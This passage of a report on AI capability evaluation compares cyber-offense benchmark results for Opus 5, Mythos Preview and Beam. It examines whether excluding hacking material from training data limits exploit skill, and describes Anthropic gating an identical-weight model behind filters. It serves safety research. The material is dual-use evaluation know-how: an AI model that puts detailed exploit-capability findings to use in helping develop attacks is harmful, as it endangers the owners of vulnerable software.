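Opus 5 remained behind Anthropic's best models in the months after its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the company's cyber tests. These included OSS-Fuzz, Firefox, ExploitBench and another test of turning known flaws into exploits.

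However, a capability can pass a fixed level even if the gap lasts. The table compares Opus 5 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview less than four months earlier because of its cyber skills.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, found a flaw | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| ExploitBench, average score out of 16 | 9.90 | 10.14 |
| Firefox, complete exploit | 70.8% | 52.4% |
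| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 12 | 4 |

Opus 5 was better than the older model at finding flaws and scored slightly higher on average on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, but it was still behind on complete exploits in the other two tests. A developer who considers a certain level of hacking skill dangerous therefore can't rely on a model staying behind the best one available. The medical filtering experiments had the same problem.

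Anthropic restricts access to its strongest general model instead of reducing the model's capabilities. Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can use, have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is safer only because its filters block more requests. Anthropic chose this approach even though it had already experimented with reducing capabilities during training, but the choice alone doesn't show that a reduction would have failed.

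### Reports from other developers

Reflection AI made a similar attempt with Beam, a large model whose weights anyone can download. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company kept practical hacking material, such as exploit collections and malware source code, out of the training data. The company also trained Beam to refuse harmful cyber requests, while training it heavily on software engineering, competitive programming and command-line use.

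Beam still became good at hacking. On 50 private hacking challenges, it did better than every other Western open-weight model tested, though worse than the leading open-weight models. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges, about half of the medium ones and none of the expert ones. It had the second-best result of any model on the 14 hard challenges, although no model solved more than six.

This profile is unusual because most of the other models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges. Beam may lack some standard facts about hacking but compensate with general problem-solving skill, or it may have refused some of the tasks. Determining how much the exclusion achieved would require a version of Beam trained on the excluded material.

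The exclusion may also have been narrower than it sounds. Reflection AI lists pretraining filters for duplicates, personal data and not-safe-for-work content, and plans filters for individual kinds of harm in future models. Beam's pretraining data therefore probably still included a lot of ordinary text about computer security. This makes Beam seem closer to Opus 5, which had no deliberate cyber training, than to the models trained on filtered data in laboratory experiments.

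The report on Beam describes no comparable exclusion for biology. Beam scored 48.5% on a molecular biology test on which expert biologists typically score below 33%. OpenAI's filtered open-weight model is still the closest case in biology.

Beam's open weights let outside researchers test the return forecast directly. They could train Beam further on ordinary programming, measure whether its hacking scores rise, and compare any change with the effect of training on the excluded material. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* also recommends fine-tuning models on harmful tasks to learn what they could do but leaves such tests to future work.
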